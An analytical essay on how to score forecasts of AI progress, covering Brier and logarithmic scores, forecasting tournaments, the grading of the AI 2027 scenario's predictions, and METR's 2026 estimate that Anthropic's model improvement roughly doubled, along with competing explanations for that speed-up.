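Here p is her probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. She scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 either way.

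The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. In base 2, a forecast of 80% scores −0.32 if the event happens and −2.32 if it doesn't.

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. If she says 70%, her expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she says 100%, it is 0.30, which is worse.

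The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens, forecasts of 10% and 1% get similar Brier scores of 0.81 and 0.98, but their logarithmic scores are −3.3 and −6.6, and a forecast of 0% scores minus infinity. The logarithmic score is more useful for comparing frameworks, because the difference between two frameworks' scores is the likelihood ratio in bits.

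The Brier score is easier to explain, especially after rescaling. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes a version that runs from 0 to 100%, where always forecasting 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. Rescaling doesn't change how forecasters rank. The Forecasting Research Institute introduced this version in March 2026 for ForecastBench, its running comparison of human and AI forecasters.

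### When five hits count as one

Suppose framework A gives each of five benchmarks an 80% chance of passing a stated score by December, and framework B gives each of them 40%. All five pass. A's average Brier score is 0.04 and B's is 0.36. On the logarithmic score, A beats B by one bit on each question. If the questions were independent, A would lead by five bits, and a reader who started at even odds between the two would end up 97% confident in A.

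Suppose all five results depend on whether AI progress is fast that year. Each benchmark has a 95% chance of passing if it is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow. The probability of fast progress must then be 83% under A to produce 80% per question, and 39% under B to produce 40%. The probability that all five pass is 0.83 × 0.95⁵, or 64%, under A, and 30% under B. If all five do pass, the likelihood ratio is 2.1, or 1.1 bits, and a reader who started at even odds should end at 68% for A.

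The first hit supplied one of those 1.1 bits. After that, supporters of both frameworks should have expected the other four benchmarks to pass too, so those results could hardly favour either framework. The average Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.36 in both cases, so a table of scores doesn't show how much evidence the results provide.

Real benchmarks seem closer to the second case. Ho and colleagues gave each model a single capability number, which predicted scores fairly well on benchmarks with more than 25 results (average R² of 0.71). A forecaster who guesses the general pace of progress correctly will be roughly right on most of a year's benchmarks, whatever her reasons.

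### Forecasts that were too low

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had released the MATH benchmark of competition problems, started a forecasting contest with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. At the time, the best system solved 6.9% of MATH. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected the best score to be 12.7% by 30 June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that it was 50.3%, far out in the upper tail of their forecast distribution.

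The forecasters also expected 57.1% on the exam questions of MMLU, but the best model reached about 68%. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark, and somewhat slower at recognising images altered to fool the model.

The miss on MATH was partly due to timing, since the winning score appeared on the day the question closed. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, commented that without this limit there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval, but that the MATH result would very likely still have surprised him. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without the limit. The MATH score of 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

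The forecasts Steinhardt himself published in July 2022 for June 2023 were much better than the previous year's. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Two questions are too few to establish that he was well calibrated, but they suggest that a forecaster can recover from a large miss by expecting faster progress, without a new theory of why progress is fast.

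A larger test began in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains, 169 people took part between June and October, and 38 of their questions had answers by mid-2025. Some participants were experts in the relevant field. Others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on earlier forecasting questions. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

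| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the experts would lead the superforecasters by six bits. But better language models led to all four, so the real lead may be closer to the 1.9 bits from the Olympiad result alone.

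Even that lead doesn't show that the experts understood AI better. Experts on climate technology were also more optimistic than superforecasters, and their forecasts were less accurate. They expected 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to be captured from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to be optimistic about their own field, and AI happened to be a field where optimistic forecasts were more accurate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

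Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either a rule that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the medians did not beat trend extrapolation either. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suits simple rules. Still, a framework more complicated than a trend line should have to predict better than one before it gets credit for its extra assumptions.

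The most recent underestimate comes from a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make new forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, they forecast the best accuracy any AI model would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

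The panel's forecast for 2026 was clearly too low, because the question was about the best recorded score. It is less clear how much ability had improved. A reader pointed out under the post that the set contained 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 16% of the time.

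This result also shows a bias in early scoring. A forecast that the year's best score will be 14% can prove too low at any time, but it can prove too high only when the year ends. Any list of forecasts resolved before their deadline will therefore contain too many underestimates. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores a set of January forecasts five months early. Its author had concluded by March that her time-horizon forecast was too low. She later concluded that AI had refuted her prediction that it could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, though on a closer look this case was ambiguous. Forecasts that were too high would not yet have shown up.

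### The 2025 survey

AI Digest's survey avoids this problem because all its questions closed at the end of 2025. It drew 421 forecasters, mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results. Forecasters could also give an 80% interval, and the last column shows the percentage of these intervals that contained the answer, which should be close to 80%.

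| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
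| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication, so the share of intervals may refer to the older figure.)

The benchmark forecasts were good, although some of their accuracy was luck. OpenAI announced its model o3 while forecasters were still submitting answers. Forecasts for FrontierMath from before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those from after it were about 10% too high. The median of 40% looks almost perfect because it combines the two groups.

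SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark where the median forecast was too high. Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems explain this, because it estimates an error rate of 5 to 10% and models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. But if the ceiling is about 84%, as OpenAI's audit implies, a forecast of 88% could not have been correct, however well the forecaster understood AI progress.

Forecasters did much worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected revenue of $16 billion, and it reached almost twice that. The error was partly due to the survey's starting figure, which dated from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that revenue was already about $6.4 billion by the end of that year, and many forecasters expected it to double or triple. Even tripling $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Meanwhile, the share of Americans who saw technology as the country's main problem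 barely rose.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the danger levels it assigns to its own models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question. Three questions are too few to show much, but here too the forecasters had no long series of numbers to extrapolate from.

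A framework that predicts benchmark scores correctly may be little help in predicting revenue, public opinion or danger. Forecasters had years of past benchmark scores, but hardly any comparable data for the other outcomes. Epoch AI points out that benchmark tasks are cleaner than real work. RE-Bench, for example, gives quick feedback on a few separate tasks, while an AI company's researchers work on many things at once in a codebase of millions of lines.

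The most useful finding for comparing frameworks is that forecasters' timelines had no clear relationship to their scores on the benchmark questions. Half of the forecasters expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and they scored −0.014 on average. The other half expected this later and averaged +0.059, on a scale where higher is better. A difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

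So a year of resolved questions barely distinguished two very different views of the future, which may be because the main disagreement wasn't about benchmarks. Ege Erdil of the company Mechanize, who expects transformative AI to take decades, differs from Lifland largely in how much he thinks benchmark scores mean, so the two could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about what 2035 will look like.

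### How fast is reality compared with *AI 2027*?

Lifland also co-wrote *AI 2027*, the scenario whose time-horizon curve had so many problems. Nobody expects every detail of a scenario to come true, but its dates can still reflect a forecast. Lifland explains on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Events should come later than a median forecast about half the time, so some lag is not by itself a failure.

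The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, converts each numerical prediction into a pace relative to the scenario, so a quantity that moved half as fast as predicted gets 0.5. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's.

The individual grades varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. Anyone who credits the forecasters for the first figure should remember that readers saw the published curve.

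The average depends on how it is calculated. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. The simple average of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors averaged within categories first, which gave 58 to 66%, because they thought compute was a weaker indicator of the pace of progress than other measures. That choice is reasonable, although it makes their own record look worse.

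In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate of AI progress to 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo settled on about 75%. The change from 65% to 75% doesn't show that progress sped up, because the two figures were calculated differently. The later figure leaves out older predictions about compute and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, one of which had been far ahead of reality. It also splits one category into two. Revenue and company valuations did grow quickly in the meantime, but measuring how much the pace changed would require regrading the same predictions by the same method.

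Single measures can also jump. In a reply published in Second Thoughts, a newsletter that had criticised the scenario, Lifland says that valuations had gone from 44% of the predicted pace to roughly on schedule within a few months. This measure moves in steps because investors revalue a company when it raises money.

The same exchange concerns how much AI speeds up AI software research. The newsletter had presented this speed-up as the most important part of the forecast and as being at 17% of the predicted level. Kokotajlo answered that he and Lifland had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. They now think it had grown about as fast as they predicted, but from a lower starting point. Nobody measured the speed-up directly at either date, so the 17% grade comes from comparing two of the forecasters' own guesses.

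The largest error in the August grading was about public attention to AI, which the scenario predicted would rise much faster than the chosen opinion survey shows. The forecasters wonder whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI does seem more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right. But forecasters rarely look for a better measure when the original one supports their forecast, and if they replace only the measures that went badly, their record will improve even though the forecasts haven't changed.

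The authors graded most of the verbal predictions as on pace. Some were easy, and the authors admit that a passage on how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it. Others are hard to score, such as the prediction that AI assistants would struggle to get widespread usage, which has no number attached. The clear failures are more informative because the scenario was specific. It gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, and the authors now estimate zero to two. It also predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened.

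Kokotajlo uses the pace to adjust the remaining dates. At 75% of the scenario's speed, AI would automate coding at the leading company by mid-2027, and at 60% by early 2028. This adjustment assumes that the scenario is right except for its speed. A reader of Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* is really two stories, a fairly normal period up to early 2027 and then an enormous discontinuity. The predictions that have come due are all from the first story, and someone who thought the discontinuity absurd could have made much the same forecasts for 2025.

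### Forecaster and framework

Many published forecasts combine a framework's output with the forecaster's own judgement. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) reported the results of two models separately from its "all-things-considered" forecast. In the August 2026 update, Lifland recalls that the model's median date for a superhuman AI coder was December 2028, but that he chose 2030 because he suspected the model contained unknown mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. If he is right, his own judgement made the forecast more accurate than the framework's output alone.

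Forecasters can make this division precise by publishing both the model's probability and their own. In the same update, Brendan Halstead's version of the model gives a 70% chance that AI will automate coding by January 2030, which he lowers to 60%. The model's forecast will score 0.22 bits better than his if this happens by then, and 0.42 bits worse if it doesn't. If he had published only the 60%, readers would judge the model by the score of his adjusted forecast.

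Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of estimating the date of automated coding, from time horizons, revenue and the speed-up of programmers, gave him nearly the same answer. He takes this as some reason for more confidence. But he chose the inputs to all three, so their agreement partly reflects the consistency of his own guesses. The authors acknowledge that their existing views may have unconsciously biased those choices.

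Ajeya Cotra's record also gives a reason to judge a forecaster separately from her framework. Her "biological anchors" model used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, and when developers could afford it. A comment under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, which found that she was close on company spending and the price of computing. But she had assumed that better algorithms would raise efficiency by 30% a year, and Alexander puts the true figure at 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow about 4-fold at the first rate and about 240-fold at the second.

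Alexander thinks this error was enough to ruin the model's date. The error came mainly from one paper about an old image-recognition task, where researchers had already found the easy improvements, and Cotra had said she was least sure of this input. The framework's basic idea could still be right with a better number, but the revised model would need new forecasts of its own. Cotra still forecast well over one year, placing third out of 421 in AI Digest's survey for 2025, but that is no evidence that her long-range model was right.

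Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between explaining and predicting in AI models. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, they turned 4,760 scientific advances into questions and tested six models on advances from after their training data ended. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79% of the time when asked which of four approaches would produce an advance. When asked whether a described advance would happen at all, it was right 49% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering no. People may differ from AI models in this respect, but the first kind of question assumes that something succeeded, as does an essay written after a surprising benchmark score.

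Short-run accuracy may not carry over to the long run either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Their track records so far therefore can't settle the disagreement about that risk.

### Remembered forecasts and unresolved ones

One of the best-known AI forecasts made outside a survey is Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of the next five years, published in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got it all right, but then lists several misses. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, which happened in late 2022, and that AI would beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, which happened in 2022. He also predicted a wave of AI propaganda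 that did not appear.

Kokotajlo's 2021 post was still an impressive forecast. But it gave no probabilities, so readers must decide afterwards whether an event that happened three years earlier than predicted counts as a hit, and admirers will tend to say it does. It would also help to know what other well-informed people expected in 2021, because Kokotajlo deserves most credit for the points on which he differed from them. Many people wrote about the future of AI that year, and readers remember his post partly because it did well.

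ForecastBench lets us count failures as well as successes. Dominus (2026) examined its prediction-market questions in *The copier line*. On these questions, each forecaster sees the current market price before answering. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the market price they saw, and none reliably did better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

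Bold claims about the next few years often can't be scored yet. *Situational awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) reviews the claims in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series and marks the most important ones as open, including human-level AI researchers by 2027. It also does not count AI revenue as a success, even though revenue had grown very quickly. Aschenbrenner had sketched about $100 billion a year, while estimates in spring 2026 ranged from roughly $45 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic to $60 billion on the most generous count.

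Changes in expected dates are not results either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human review, describes how forecasts of general AI have moved closer. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected wait for general AI fell from about 50 years to about five. In a large survey of researchers, the median date for AI that outperforms humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 within a year.

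These shifts show that many people changed their minds, perhaps for good reasons, but not that the earlier forecasters were wrong. If the dates slip back, that won't refute the later forecasts either until the dates have passed. Rewording the question can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as that year's change. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

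### Questions that could separate rival frameworks

The newsletter Second Thoughts originally claimed that people who expect an explosion of AI progress and people who expect a more complicated path make the same predictions until very strong AI exists. Lifland objected that there should be plenty of evidence before then, although it will take care to interpret. Second Thoughts agreed and changed the sentence to say that the predictions do not differ much. Whether a track record can help depends largely on finding questions on which the two groups' predictions differ.

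Suppose framework A gives an event 60% and framework B gives it 55%. If A is right about the probability, the question will on average yield

0.6 × log₂(60/55) + 0.4 × log₂(40/45)

or about 0.007 bits in A's favour. If A gives 80% and B gives 20%, the average is 1.2 bits. One question of the second kind is worth about 160 of the first, even if those are all independent. Most benchmark questions of the past few years have probably been of the first kind for the rival views that people care about, which would explain why the two halves of AI Digest's survey scored alike.

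Supporters of a framework should also say how the answers to their questions are correlated. If A and B both published the probability that all five benchmarks would pass, alongside the five separate probabilities, a reader could see that the five results together carried about one bit of information.

Dated intermediate predictions let people test a distant claim earlier. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by then, although it puts the chance of this at only about 6%. It adds that a more precise prediction would have been better, with intermediate ones that people could check before 2027. A company that gets the first two intermediate predictions wrong should lose credit at that point, before the final date arrives.

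Someone other than the forecaster should decide the result. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks in 2025, so AI Digest could not resolve one of its questions. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), the institute asked its expert panelists what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. It reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The panel will also settle the question by its own vote, so the forecasters are predicting their own later opinions.

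A forecast scored on an outside measurement still needs to name its source. The starting FrontierMath score of about 25% for o3 was OpenAI's figure, but Epoch AI measured at most 18.7% for the same model and used its own tests for the final result. A forecaster who correctly expected a gain of 16 points on OpenAI's numbers could have been wrong on Epoch AI's. On 17 January 2026, the AI Futures Project invited forecasts for that year, again on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, but also on how much AI speeds up work. The speedup will be the hardest to score, because who was right could easily depend on whether it is measured with a randomised trial or a survey of a company's own staff.

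## Which explanation of Anthropic's faster progress since October 2025 is best supported?

METR tried to find out from inside Anthropic whether AI progress has sped up and why. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR published its conclusions on 5 November, and commentators soon disagreed about what caused the faster progress.

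### What METR found

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They based this judgement on everything they saw, whereas the more precise figure of 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) comes from AECI scores alone.

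Anthropic's own figures help to translate this into points on the index. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, it reported that a line through eight of its leading models, up to Opus 4.6, rose by about 13.6 AECI points a year. If METR's baseline was similar, the new pace is about 26 points a year. (The two can't match exactly, because METR's baseline ends in October 2025 and Opus 4.6 came out the following February.)

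The interval leaves out a lot of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, or about 15 to 39 points a year, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

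This assumption matters so much partly because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, with the best models getting almost everything right. On the index's S-shaped curve, a rise from 95% to 97% implies more than six times the capability gain of a rise from 50% to 52%. A few lucky answers can therefore change the slope noticeably when scores are near 100%.

Anthropic's redactions cover most of METR's best evidence and include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In a reply carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its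 own analysis of its speed of progress.

Readers can't see most of the evidence for METR's conclusion, so they have to judge it partly by the team's independence and prior expectations. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. It probably matters more that, by thezvi's account, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, since people who reach a conclusion they thought unlikely have usually seen evidence that changed their minds. METR explains that research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so a marked speed-up would probably require remarkable growth in some other input. But team members still disagreed with one another, and METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

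### Who had said what beforehand

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and objected that its argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI fully automates research. The objection described the mechanism six months before METR measured its effect at Anthropic, but didn't quantify it.

In July, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to supply one. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa argued that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. A standard formula from economics shows how such a calculation can work:

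output = code^s × other work^(1−s)

Here s is the share of time a researcher used to spend on coding. If she still does the same amount of other work, producing eight times as much code multiplies her output by 8^s, which is 2 if s is one third and about 2.8 if s is one half.

Readers of Kwa's note objected that work other than coding may limit the gain. If half of a researcher's work is not coding and nothing can replace it, even instant coding only doubles her output, and she has no use for more than twice the code. Most of the new code from an eightfold increase would then add little. One reader could now test product ideas more quickly but was finding good ones about as often as before. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with him and that only Claude had checked his mathematics.

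In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also states that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

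These numbers measure different things. Kwa's concerns a researcher's output, Anthropic's factor of 2 concerns the effect of AI on its research, and METR's 1.9 is the change in Anthropic's pace from all causes. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration. 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so without AI Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.18 times the old rate. AI multiplies that rate by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6.

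Greenblatt reportedly forecast 1.15 to 1.3 for this year. If he meant the effect of AI, the estimate of 1.6 is well above his range. But METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3, and the same calculation then gives about 1.2 for AI, which is within his range. His forecast looks too low, but METR's study doesn't refute it.

Anthropic's own estimates came closest to METR's, but its staff had seen the scores of unreleased models. The accuracy of the estimates shows that the staff had good data, and it is much weaker evidence that they are right about why progress sped up.

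### The rival explanations

The explanations were all made to fit the AECI scores, so they differ mainly in what they imply about other evidence. The table gives the simplest version of each. Here, "public ECI" means the best score of any public model.

| Explanation | Unreleased Anthropic models | Other laboratories | Public ECI | Messy work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted research | Growth stays fast or speeds up | Faster where researchers have strong models | Speeds up after a delay | Some gains, possibly later |
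| Spending and other inputs | Growth follows budgets and hiring | Faster wherever inputs grow as fast | Speeds up | Some gains |
| Catching up | Growth falls back once Anthropic leads | No change | No change | Claude gains, the best system doesn't |
| Slow baseline | Growth stays at its present rate | No change | No change | No change at other companies |
| Single step at Mythos Preview | Old rate of growth from a higher level | No change | One jump | One jump |
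| Well-specified tasks only | Fast growth on the index | Same pattern | Speeds up | Little change |

Some evidence fits every explanation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published two weeks after the Anthropic study, presents METR's evaluations of public models on skills that matter for AI research. The conclusion in its title hardly favours one explanation over another, because models would be improving rapidly under any of them.

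### AI-assisted research

One Anthropic researcher told METR that some experiments used to seem not worth running because coding a single idea could take up to two days. With AI assistance, staff now try far more ideas. If more ideas lead to more improvements, and better models then make it easier to try ideas, progress should speed up without faster growth in training compute, which is what METR found. METR also thinks that AI's contribution has grown over time.

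The timing fits this account poorly. The faster growth began around October 2025, before Anthropic had its strongest models, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. METR's 80% figure is for October 2026, not the whole year. If AI's share of the extra progress had risen steadily from, say, 20% to 80% over the year while the pace stayed at 1.9, AI would have produced only half of the year's extra progress.

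Staff opinion adds little evidence. The Indian Express reports that, in informal Slack polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, and in May it criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The 12 is consistent with the 1.9 if the pace of progress rises roughly as the fourth root of productivity (12^0.26 is about 1.9), but that exponent is chosen to fit the poll result, and nobody has measured it.

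If this account is right, other companies with strong models should also be speeding up. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) in the spring estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. These estimates are also self-reports, and METR suspects that the highest are exaggerated, but they suggest that people outside Anthropic noticed a growing benefit over the same period.

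### Spending, hiring and other inputs

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. The writer Ramez Naam summarises their analysis in *The Real World vs the Graphs* and adds that it does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

METR's finding about compute doesn't rule this explanation out, because it concerns the compute used for training, and a company can also hire more researchers, buy more data or run more small experiments. Another Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speed-up. Anthropic could afford to hire. Todd estimated early in 2026 that its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, against three- to fourfold for OpenAI.

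The two explanations also overlap, because some of the money pays for AI agents that help with the research. An economist might count this as higher spending and METR might count it as AI assistance, even if they agreed on the facts.

Even with perfect data, there may be no single correct percentage for AI's share of the acceleration. Suppose the pace of progress rises with the square root of research effort, hiring doubled that effort, and AI multiplied it by 1.8. Total effort is then 3.6 times as large, and progress is 1.9 times as fast. With hiring but no AI, the pace would have been 1.41 times the original, so AI seems to account for 54% of the acceleration. With AI but no hiring, it would have been 1.34 times the original, so AI alone would have produced only 38% of the acceleration. Both percentages are correct answers to slightly different questions. For METR's 80% to be right, AI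 would have to have added much more than hiring did, but the figure could still shift by ten or twenty percentage points depending on the method.

If growth in staff and experiments explains Anthropic's faster progress, a company with weaker models but equally fast growth should speed up as much as Anthropic did, whereas it should speed up less if AI is the cause. Testing this requires comparable figures from at least two companies, and even within Anthropic, METR found no consensus on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

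### Catching up, or starting slowly

Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. A company that is behind can progress faster than the leaders, partly because others have already shown which methods work. Its progress should then slow once it catches up.

Catching up can explain only part of the acceleration. If the frontier kept moving at 13.6 points a year while Anthropic moved at 26, Anthropic must have been about 12 points behind in October 2025 to be level a year later. The time horizon doubles about every five points, so a 12-point gap means a horizon about five times shorter. But Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of nearly five hours, while OpenAI's GPT-5, released three months earlier, had one of 2 hours 17 minutes. So on software tasks, at least, Anthropic had finished any catching up almost as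 soon as the acceleration began.

Anthropic may have caught up in other areas. Claude models used to do worse on a benchmark with images than the index implied, and fixing such a weakness raises a company's index without advancing the frontier. Catching up could therefore be a real part of the 1.9, especially early in the period.

A closely related explanation is that Anthropic's earlier progress was slow, which makes its later progress look fast by comparison. METR warns that there are reasons to think Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4. If 1.4 is the better measure of what changed, Anthropic's old rate was about 26% below normal (1.4/1.9 ≈ 0.74).

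But 1.4 may not be the better measure. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between the figures. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been greater than its figures show, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the second is right, the rivals' scores are less trustworthy and the lower figure could be misleading. The 1.4 figure also doesn't show that other companies accelerated, because the pool includes Anthropic's models, which could have produced much of the rise on their own.

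Public data don't settle this. The speed-up that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models began before October 2025, so METR's baseline should already include some of it.

### A single step at Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 AECI points above Anthropic's old trend line. The next model, Opus 4.7, scored only 1.0 points above that line, which is within the usual scatter. Perhaps one unusually successful training run produced Mythos Preview and nothing else changed.

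Mythos Preview fits both a one-time jump and a lasting change of slope. METR tested it in March 2026, five months after the faster growth began. By then, an extra 12 points a year would have put Anthropic's best model about 5 points above the old line, close to the 5.8 that Anthropic reported.

Opus 4.7's score is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic's best models are improving, because Anthropic already had a stronger model, Mythos Preview, and a company can release a weaker model for many reasons, including cost. The score therefore does little to support the step, even though a lasting acceleration should have lifted later models too. Mythos Preview may also have become available too late to contribute much to Opus 4.7.

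The unreleased models are a better test. Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. METR dated models by when most employees could use them, which puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline. If growth had returned to the old rate after a single jump, these models would have stayed about 5.8 points above the old trend line. If the growth rate had changed lastingly, the last of them would have been about 12 points above it.

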